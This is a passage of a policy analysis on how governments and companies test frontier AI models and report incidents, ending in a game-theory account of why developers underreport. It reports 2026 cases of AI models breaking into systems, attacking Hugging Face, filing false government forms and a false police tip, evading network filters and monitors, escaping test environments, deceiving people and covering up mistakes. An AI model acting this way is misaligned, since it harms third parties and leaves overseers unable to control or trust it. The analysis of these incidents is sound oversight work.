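In September the administration added a third voluntary arrangement, an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it. Microsoft, one of CAISI's five partners, is not among the signatories, and Meta and Nvidia were not among the five.

Besides hiring an auditor, each company agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company should also announce, by the end of the year, a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for those controls should follow in January. The companies promised only to "aim" for the January meeting of the board committee that will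 review compliance.

The accord might improve testing inside the companies, but it does not give the government a model to examine. Each company chooses and hires its own auditor, who does not have to finish the audit before a release. No law penalises a signatory that misses a deadline.

### Britain's institute

UK AISI, like CAISI, has almost no powers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is not a regulator, and cannot stop a launch. No Act of Parliament entitles it to access to models. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release but sometimes afterwards, and they decide how long it has to test and how far to remove the safeguards. It has sometimes tested models jointly with its American counterpart, as with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

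The institute reported in its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report that it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. CAISI's figure of more than 40 counts evaluations, and one model can go through several, so the two totals don't show which body has tested more models.

### What the EU, Illinois and China require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which the provider must document. The provider's own staff may do all of this work. The same article also requires providers to report serious incidents.

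Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept more. They commit to having qualified, independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

- The new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks the provider has already assessed. A small update to an existing model might qualify, but a large jump in capability should not.
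- The provider looked for qualified evaluators in good time, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible while few people can do this work, but a reluctant provider could also use it as an excuse. How much it weakens the rule depends on how closely the AI Office checks the provider's search for evaluators. After release, signatories also give outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

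European law does not require approval before a model is released. A signatory to the code sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks by about the time of launch, but the office does not have to approve the report. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious systemic risk, order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers that declined to sign, such as Meta, are subject to the same powers and must also evaluate their models, but they have not made the code's specific commitment to use outside evaluators.

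American states have concentrated on disclosure. California and New York both require large developers to publish how much outsiders took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did. Illinois will go further from 2028, when its SB 315 begins to require audits. An audit ordinarily compares what a company did with what its safety framework says it will do. An auditor might discover that a promised test never took place, but could complete the audit by reading records and interviewing staff, without any outside test of the model.

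China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general chatbots. Under a 2024 technical standard, the provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and the model must answer at least 90% of a random sample acceptably. The provider submits the results to the local branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can also test the model with its own questions. The law calls this submission a filing, but it works much like a permit because a provider cannot lawfully launch if the regulator won't accept it.

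Most of those 31 risks concern content, such as political speech that the state forbids, discrimination and infringement of privacy. Passing the assessment is therefore weak evidence that a model can't help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. The duty also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally may never have to file. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the World Internet Conference, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set beforehand. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment.

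| Arrangement | Who tests or checks | Must release wait for approval? | May a developer decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other US agencies | No | Yes |
| Framework under the June 2026 order | US government, for up to 30 days | No | Yes |
| White House accord | Internal team and an auditor the company hires | No | Yes |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | No |
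| EU Code of Practice | The developer and usually outside evaluators | No | Yes, by not signing |
| Illinois, SB 315, from 2028 | An auditor reviews the developer | No | No |
| China, public services | The developer, then the regulator if it chooses | In effect, yes | No |

### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill on 10 November that would turn the voluntary federal review into a compulsory one. It would work as follows, on the account in MeriTalk:

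1. The Commerce Department writes regulations for covered models, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.
2. Before first releasing a covered model, or deploying one it has substantially modified, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
3. The NSA has 30 days to examine whether the model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
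4. The review may run for another 30 days. This can happen only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.
5. The NSA makes recommendations, and the developer generally has to implement them before it can deploy.
6. If the government does not complete the review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

Suppose a developer gives the NSA access on 1 March 2027. The first period ends on 31 March and the extension on 30 April. If the NSA recommends on 20 April that the developer strengthen the model's refusals of hacking requests, the developer must do so before releasing the model, even if that takes until June. If the NSA has not finished by 30 April, the developer can release the model the next day, even if the reviewers are still worried.

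The bill would thus require developers to give an outsider access to their models and to get something close to government approval, with a time limit on the government. The limit protects developers from a regulator that never answers. It also means an overloaded NSA would let models through unexamined, which becomes more likely the more often developers make substantial modifications. The bill's effect would depend heavily on who decides whether a developer has implemented a recommendation, since a vague recommendation could keep a model off the market long after the 60 days.

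A Senate bill, S. 5061, would require developers to register frontier models and give the NSA the weights at least 21 days before putting a model on the market, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available, or $3 million over 30 days. That minimum penalty is modest for a company earning billions.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate negotiators' draft

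Anthropic has pitched its own bill to members of Congress. According to CNA, which relays reporting by Politico and Reuters, the bill would require developers to test frontier models, disclose the results and submit to periodic reviews by independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Representative Josh Gottheimer doubts that private testers can replace a government review, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

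An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and arise from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. No other agency or official could suspend a model. A developer that lost its best models because of an administrative letter in June has an obvious interest in requiring the government to go to a judge, though the requirement would protect its competitors equally.

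In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, attributes these terms to unnamed aides and others close to the talks, and reports that no text had appeared by mid-September. The negotiators had not settled who would run the tests, though Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

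The three proposals differ most in whether a model can be on the market before anyone has proved it safe or dangerous. The American AI Security Act would keep a model off the market for up to 60 days while the NSA reviews it. Anthropic's draft would let a company release a model, or keep it on the market, unless the government persuades a judge to stop it. The Senate negotiators would let the government act without first going to court, leaving the company to challenge the decision there. Pre-deployment tests can often show only that a catastrophe is possible, and in those cases Anthropic's standard of imminent risk would rarely stop a release. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

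The elections have changed who will write the next bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell is likely to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee now that Democrats have won the Senate. Her principles, published in October without legislative text, call for standards set by NIST, "continuous" testing by the government and third parties, and independent audits, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). An aide suggested that officials with national security expertise might test for weapons risks, while outside groups might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape. Cantwell took no part in the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, so their draft may not go forward in its present form under the new majority.

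## How well has voluntary participation worked in AI?

Voluntary participation has given the public much information about AI incidents. Some of it is more detailed than any law requires, but much of it came months late. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins, false government forms and a failed emergency stop, most of which no law seems to have required them to disclose. In several other cases, an outsider made the incident public before the company did. Promises about future conduct have proved less reliable than disclosures, and Anthropic dropped its best-known promise in February.

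The table compares nine incidents, or groups of incidents, from 2026. "Detection" means the developer's own discovery unless the table says otherwise.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected or to government | Publication | Who went public first | Did a reporting duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model breaks into an outside system during an evaluation | January | By 9 September | Unclear | 9 September | Anthropic | Perhaps a state data-breach law |
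| Three similar break-ins by Anthropic models | From April | From 23 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic | None evident |
| Google's Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | The press; Google then confirmed it | Unclear |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Axios and Anthropic, the same day | None evident |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister | None in Australia |
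| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July, over five days | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face found the attack itself | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | Not California's; perhaps the EU's |
| Anthropic model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police and Anthropic, the same day | None evident |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 4 September | Independent researchers | None evident |
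| OpenAI model gets around network filters in training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI | None evident |

### Late detection and late reporting

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated exercise in which it made up tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in the form as if it might have information about a killing. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable, but Anthropic did not know about the incident for most of that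 time.

As with the Medicare break-in, a duty to report would have directly shortened only the second interval. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, with a definition of an incident that covered both cases, Philadelphia would have heard 75 days after the event instead of 81, and Services Australia after 57 days instead of 83. (The Australian government's figure of 84 days, in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.) Even with perfect compliance, both would have waited about two months or more.

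*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model under test submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website. Anthropic found the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, at most two and a half weeks after finding them and more than four months after the first was submitted.

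Anthropic was even slower to find its models' break-ins during cybersecurity evaluations. The earliest of the three it disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. Its first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a fourth, from January, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In the January break-in, the model read the personal information of someone connected with the organisation, so a state data-breach law might have applied, depending on what the information was. Casar (2026), a member of Congress who had asked Anthropic for its logs, wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the three break-ins disclosed in July.

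A company can also miss incidents of a kind it isn't looking for. In early September Anthropic said it had widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins beyond the four. By the end of the month it had found the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip. Neither was a break-in, so a search for break-ins could easily have missed both.

Some delays occur between detection and reporting. Casar notes, citing OpenAI's report, that a team at the company noticed in late May that its models were communicating without permission, but nobody recognised how much this mattered or escalated it. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Under a law whose reporting deadline runs from a "reasonable belief", lawyers could argue at length about whether the team's observation was enough to start it. The observation was at least a near miss, and a reporting scheme that covered near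 misses might have prompted somebody to ask about it in June.

Good monitoring can cut the time to detect an incident from months to minutes. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands*. The automatic switch that should have ended the run then failed, and engineers needed about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. OpenAI made the incident public within days. It presumably reported faster than in the Medicare case partly because it didn't have to reconstruct the event from old logs.

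### Who told the public

In four of the nine cases, someone other than the developer first made the incident public. In one of them, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems before the public knew whose agent it was. The agents had spent five days breaking into outside computers to reach those systems, according to OpenAI's account as relayed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, according to its August technical report, and admitted this the next day.

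A group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective uncovered the German case when it found about 18,000 posts on a little-known wiki, written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. OpenAI confirmed the incident after the group published its findings on 4 September. It added that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Google confirmed its May incident about four months later, and only after a press report.

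Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own standard on 16 September, together with six cases in which its models had, among other things, covered up mistakes, invented data and moved files onto the open internet. OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within twelve if they needed a minor investigation. The Medicare break-in was not among the six cases, though OpenAI had known about it for over a month. Incidents that affect a third party, which matter most to outsiders, have no fixed deadline. They go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", where it intends to give a first notice "as soon as possible".

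A decent reason for a slow track is that announcing a vulnerability before its owner has repaired it helps criminals. Services Australia confirmed the flaw in its portal only on 15 September, five days after OpenAI's email. According to documents that Information Age describes, the agency's chief information security officer then planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and a minister's staff worried that the company might go public before the government was ready. The prime minister's office heard of the incident only on 19 September. So the Australian government shares responsibility for the two weeks between the email and KBIA's report of the prime minister's announcement, but not for the 29 days before the email.

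### What the volunteers did well

Some voluntary disclosures worked quickly. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic began to review its own evaluations two days later, and by 30 July it had disclosed three break-ins that it had missed for up to three months, as PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports. One company's admission helped a competitor find its own problems without a regulator having to pass the message on. This benefit to others is what makes incident reports a public good.

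Philadelphia's police would probably never have known about the false tip if Anthropic hadn't told them. Their website had marked it as spam, and they found it in the records only after the company contacted them. A company could have kept quiet with little risk.

The documents that companies publish voluntarily are often detailed and unflattering. Anthropic had promised to report on the risk of sabotage by each of its future frontier models, and in February it published a report on Claude Opus 4.6, as SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* recounts. The company wrote that in some computer-use tests the model had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons. This finding made headlines, including Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Anthropic's summary for a later model, Opus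 5.5, says the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in experiments where it could not complete the task any other way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how outsiders misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. State laws require summaries of some risk assessments, but in much less detail.

Anthropic's disclosures were incomplete. Its October report did not name the government website where its model had submitted forms, and the figures on visa applications came from a State Department official, who gave them to Axios. In August, Anthropic also did not answer Casar's question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environment in the past year, and whether it had told anyone. Common Dreams reports that David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable, told people not to celebrate OpenAI for disclosing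 the Hugging Face attack because, he argued, the company had put lives at risk in the first place.

Both companies seem to accept that goodwill is a weak basis for notifying victims of a breach. In October they told Australia's parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify victims and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Coming forward has so far done OpenAI little harm. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Medicare break-in violated no current Australian law and that the company is not expected to face consequences.

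It is hard to know how much companies would disclose without political pressure. Almost all of the disclosures in the table came after the Hugging Face attack, when Congress was already discussing compulsory reporting and journalists were looking for more cases. A company may then disclose an incident because it expects someone else to reveal it. The 2026 record also partly reflects the threat of a law, so it may overstate how well voluntary reporting works.

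### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

No table can include incidents that companies never disclose and outsiders never discover. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them not yet public. That figure is not comparable with the nine rows above, because it includes failed attempts and tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave, and most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone. But the public cases are clearly a small selection, made mostly by the companies themselves.

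Companies also decide how to classify an event. When OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, it said it did not consider any of the actions breaches. It may have been right, but the public had to rely mainly on the company's own account.

The number of incidents a company publishes is the number that happen, times the share it detects, times the share of those it publishes. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents a year. One detects 60 and publishes half, so the public sees 30. The other detects 10 and publishes one. The second company looks thirty times safer, though its models are no safer and its monitoring is much worse. For the same reason, the many entries for OpenAI and Anthropic in the table are poor evidence that their models misbehave more than their competitors' models.

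Databases compiled from news reports have a similar problem. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a raw count depends on how willing people are to report, how much AI systems are used, and how often that use causes harm. They tried to count conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. In one public database, they found two matching entries for 2024, each representing one case, and twelve for 2025, together representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

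Those numbers don't show that chatbots became thousands of times more dangerous in a year. Six of the twelve entries concerned individuals and three described safety tests, so most of the total presumably came from the other three, which were composites. One of these drew on OpenAI's statement about its users. A company can therefore raise the count enormously by publishing an honest estimate, or avoid adding to it by publishing nothing.

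### How companies score against their promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing, information-sharing and protection of model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

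A company that scored zero on that item may still protect its model weights, because the scores measure only what is public and companies have reasons not to disclose their security measures. Still, outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise when they can't check whether it has been kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve of the twenty had published one by 2025. That is a respectable share for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, but the count doesn't measure whether the companies follow their frameworks, which is harder to check.

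The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, has independent experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index. The highest overall grade in the late 2025 edition was a C+. The institute found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers it checked (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). OpenAI described internal incident response plans in a survey, so the finding concerns commitments to tell others about incidents rather than preparation for them.

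The five companies differed more on narrower promises. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its second safety level provides. Google DeepMind said only that it would "aim" to share information about a model that posed a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. OpenAI had, however, published eight reports since February 2024 on misuse of its models by criminals and foreign governments, which is less embarrassing for a company to report than the actions of its own agents.

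Four of the five, all except xAI, had also signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. How much they share is unclear. OpenAI's September 2026 framework filled one of the gaps in the index, but the company announced it twelve days after outsiders exposed the German incident.

### Promises that companies rewrite

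Companies can also change their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company gave competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation as its reasons, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026).

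Thirteen days earlier, Anthropic had kept its promise to publish the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. The report took staff time and drew some bad headlines, while a pause could have lost the company its place in the market. Companies are probably most likely to keep voluntary promises when doing so requires little sacrifice, which is a serious weakness if the promises that require more matter most in an emergency.

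The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has also reworded two of its risk thresholds. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" people trying to make one. It now covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says that its models do not meet the new threshold but may give significant help to people trying to make such weapons, so they might well have met the old one.

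The company may have had good technical reasons for the change, and it published the change, but no outsider had to approve it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but had not done so. State law only partly solves this problem. California, for example, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but lets them replace a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons.

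Companies sometimes do more than they promised. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, though no law required it to. It said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. OpenAI alone decides when that is, so competitors and the public cannot hold it to the pause.

### Who let outsiders test models before release

Voluntary testing started slowly. At the Bletchley Park summit in England in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most had not yet given Britain's institute pre-release access. By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five developers, and Meta was the main American holdout.

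Some of this cooperation was not entirely voluntary. CBS News reported that earlier in 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, had blocked OpenAI and Anthropic from launching their newest models until the companies' assurances satisfied it. Developers that submit to voluntary tests also apparently can't count on the government to stand by the results. A person close to Anthropic told reporters that the company had worked with the government to test its Fable 5 model and received approval to deploy it on 9 June, according to the Miami Herald. The Commerce Department's export-control letter took the model off the market the same month.

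A company that works with one government may still turn down another. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, objected that the country could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models in time. A day after the report, Anthropic said it had signed an agreement with METR. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company being tested chooses its examiner, though METR may be an excellent one.

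Near-universal participation in the United States gave CAISI more models to test, but it does not seem to have prevented the incidents of 2026. The government had worked with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 before its release, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards alongside an unreleased model, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the other incidents in the table also happened during the developers' own training or testing, so a government test shortly before release comes too late to prevent them. After the Hugging Face attack, Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, argued that the government cannot rely on release tests alone and needs to see what companies are building and what their models are doing.

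Outside tests can also cause incidents. Liu and Gold report in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* that while UK AISI was testing Anthropic and OpenAI models with lowered safeguards, Anthropic's most advanced model used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. A reporting duty that applied only to developers might not cover an incident that began in a government laboratory.

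## Why do developers hold back when all would gain?

Developers hold back because a developer that reports an incident bears the whole burden of reporting it but receives only part of the benefit. OpenAI got bad headlines when it admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face, while Anthropic got a useful warning. If every developer reported promptly, each would probably be better off. But each would do better still by reading the others' reports and writing none. Economists study this problem with a simple model called the linear public goods game.

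### Five developers, one report each

Suppose five developers each have one incident they could report. A report costs the developer that files it 10 in staff time, legal advice and embarrassment. It creates benefits of 30, which the five share equally, so each gets 6. The reporting developer benefits too, even though it already knows what happened. For example, the other four might fix a flaw that would otherwise have caused a scandal for the whole industry.

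A developer that reports alone gains 6 and loses 10, for a net loss of 4. If all five report, each gains 30 and loses 10, for a net gain of 20. A developer that stays silent while the other four report gains 24 and loses nothing.

| Other developers that report | Gain from reporting | Gain from staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 24 |

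In every row, a developer gets 4 more by staying silent than by reporting, so it doesn't need to guess what the others will do. All five stay silent and get 0, although each would have got 20 if all had reported.

The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let *n* be the number of developers, *c* the cost of a report and *b* its total benefit, shared equally. If *k* others report, a developer gets (*k* + 1)*b*/*n* − *c* by reporting and *kb*/*n* by staying silent. Reporting therefore changes its payoff by *b*/*n* − *c*, however many others report. If *c* is more than *b*/*n* but less than *b*, nobody reports, even though every developer would be better off if they all did. In the example, *c* is 10, *b*/*n* is 6 and *b* is 30.

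If the total benefit of a report were fixed at 30, two developers would get 15 each and both would write reports, but four would get only 7.5 each and none would. Information is a little different, because a sixth developer can read a report without leaving less for the other five. If the sixth also gained 6, the author would still lose 4, but the group would miss out on a net gain of 26 for each unwritten report, up from 20.

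### Why some developers report anyway

So far the example leaves out any benefit that goes only to the developer that reports. Reporting may improve its reputation with customers or help it win government contracts. A developer with a private gain of *g* reports if *b*/*n* + *g* is greater than *c*. In the example, *g* has to exceed 4.

Suppose the five developers have private gains of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7. The last two report and get 7 and 9, while the other three don't report and get 12 each. Participation can therefore be partial even if no company is more public-spirited than the others. Partial participation can also leave most of the possible gain unrealized. Here the five get 52 in total, and they would get 116 if all of them reported.

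A developer's private gain from reporting also depends on the incident. It is higher for misuse by criminals, which OpenAI has reported on regularly, than for a break-in by the company's own AI agent. It is also higher when journalists might uncover the incident anyway. Adding 2 to every developer's private gain would persuade the developer at 3 to report, but not the ones at 0 and 1.

A developer often gains more itself from pre-deployment testing than from reporting incidents, because it also gets expert help, as Anthropic did from CAISI. If that help is worth 5 to a developer, and a test otherwise has the same drawbacks and benefits as a report, the developer will submit its model without pressure. That could be why five developers have agreements with CAISI while incident reporting remains patchy, though signing an agreement is also easier than handing over every model.

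When most people have almost no private reason to contribute to a public database, a few contributors with unusual motives can end up doing much of the work for everyone else. Anyone may submit an entry to the AI Incident Database, which collects real-world harms and near harms, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that it offered no incentive to do so. Four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents it held in May 2024. They were not developers reporting on themselves, so the parallel is rough.

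### Whether to join at all

Developers could try to solve this problem by signing an agreement that obliges every member to report. If all five sign, each gets 20 instead of 0. The Coase theorem in economics suggests that they will reach such a deal. It states that if bargaining costs nothing and contracts are enforceable, the parties will agree on an efficient result, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

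Dixit and Olson (2000) argued in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?* that this overlooks an earlier choice. If participation is truly voluntary, each party first decides whether to join the negotiation, and only those who join then bargain.

Suppose some of the five developers join the agreement, and those members do whatever is best for them as a group. With two members, a report costs 10 and is worth 12 to them together, so both report. Larger groups gain even more from each report. A lone member would gain only 6 from a report that costs 10, so it doesn't report.

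| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 18 |
| 4 | 14 | 24 |
| 5 | 20 | – |

If four developers have joined, the fifth gets 24 by staying out and would get 20 by joining, so it doesn't join. Any of the four can then raise its gain from 14 to 18 by leaving, and any of the remaining three can go from 8 to 12 the same way, which leaves two members. Neither of those leaves, because the other would stop reporting and both would get 0 instead of 2. The five developers together gain 40 out of a possible 100, and 36 of that goes to the three that contribute nothing.

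In their own version of the problem, Dixit and Olson found outcomes that ranged from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs, such as the cost of negotiating, eliminated the efficient one. A cost of joining has a similar effect in the example. If membership costs each company 3 in meetings and lawyers' fees, the two remaining members lose 1 each and would rather leave. Larger groups still make a profit, but their members leave, as before, because each does better outside. Joining costs of 15 in total can therefore prevent an agreement that would leave the five developers 85 better off.

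Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, reached a similar conclusion for public goods that a group can supply in any amount. They considered rules that treat identical members alike and give an efficient result for those who join. In some cases, no such rules can make everyone want to join, because the rules bind only members and outsiders still benefit from what the members pay for.

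The problem grows with the size of the group. Saijo and Yamato (2008), in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms*, calculated how many others could stay out before a free rider would be worse off than under full membership. In a group of five identical members, one can gain by leaving as long as no more than two of the other four stay out as well. In a group of ten, the limit is five of the other nine, and in a group of 100 it is 62 of the other 99. The developer example has different costs and benefits, and a developer gains by leaving only if no other developer follows. A developer that leaves alone gets 24 instead of 20, but if one more leaves with it, both get 18. A developer's decision therefore depends heavily on whether it expects its departure to lead others to leave.

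If members can pay an outsider to report, each developer would rather be the outsider. When four developers have joined, a report by the fifth would leave it 4 worse off and bring the members 24 altogether. The members could pay it 5 to report, and all five would be better off, but the fifth would then have 25 and each member only 18.75.

Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, describe a similar difficulty between two families who want an electricity cable to their island. If they share the cost of the better cable, each gains 8. A family that refuses to pay can negotiate access once the other has laid a cable, and ends up with 10. Ellingsen and Paltseva later examined a wider range of negotiations in *Confining the Coase Theorem* and found that two parties reach an efficient result, but that three or more may fail to when participation is voluntary.

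Members could also keep their reports from outsiders. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it from the others. In the example, an outsider would then get nothing from the four members' reports but would get 20 if it joined, so it would no longer benefit from free riding. However, the first developer to report would still lose 4 unless another joined it, so each needs some assurance that others will report too. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers could pay a deposit in advance and get it back in stages as they participate in good faith.

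Excluding non-members does only so much to encourage joining, though. Members would be very unlikely to withhold an urgent warning from a rival whose model might cause a disaster, and a developer that expects such warnings has less reason to join.

### When each member is pivotal

A member is pivotal if the arrangement would fail without it. Both members of the two-company agreement are pivotal, which is why neither leaves. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied public goods that a group gets only if enough people contribute. They found that having exactly enough contributors is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

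Suppose that three of the five developers must report before it becomes clear how agents escape from tests, and that each of the five then gains 18. If two have already reported, a third gets 8 by reporting and 0 by staying silent, so it reports. The other two can stay silent and still get 18. Reports from three large firms may therefore be enough, without any pressure on the rest.

Developers may struggle to settle which three of them will report. Universal silence is also an equilibrium, because a single report achieves nothing. Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, analysed identical players who choose at the same time and cannot agree on who will contribute. Each player contributes only if its chance of being pivotal is high enough to justify the cost. In the three-report example, that chance must be at least 10/18, or about 56%.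 With five developers it can't exceed 37.5%, so nobody reports.

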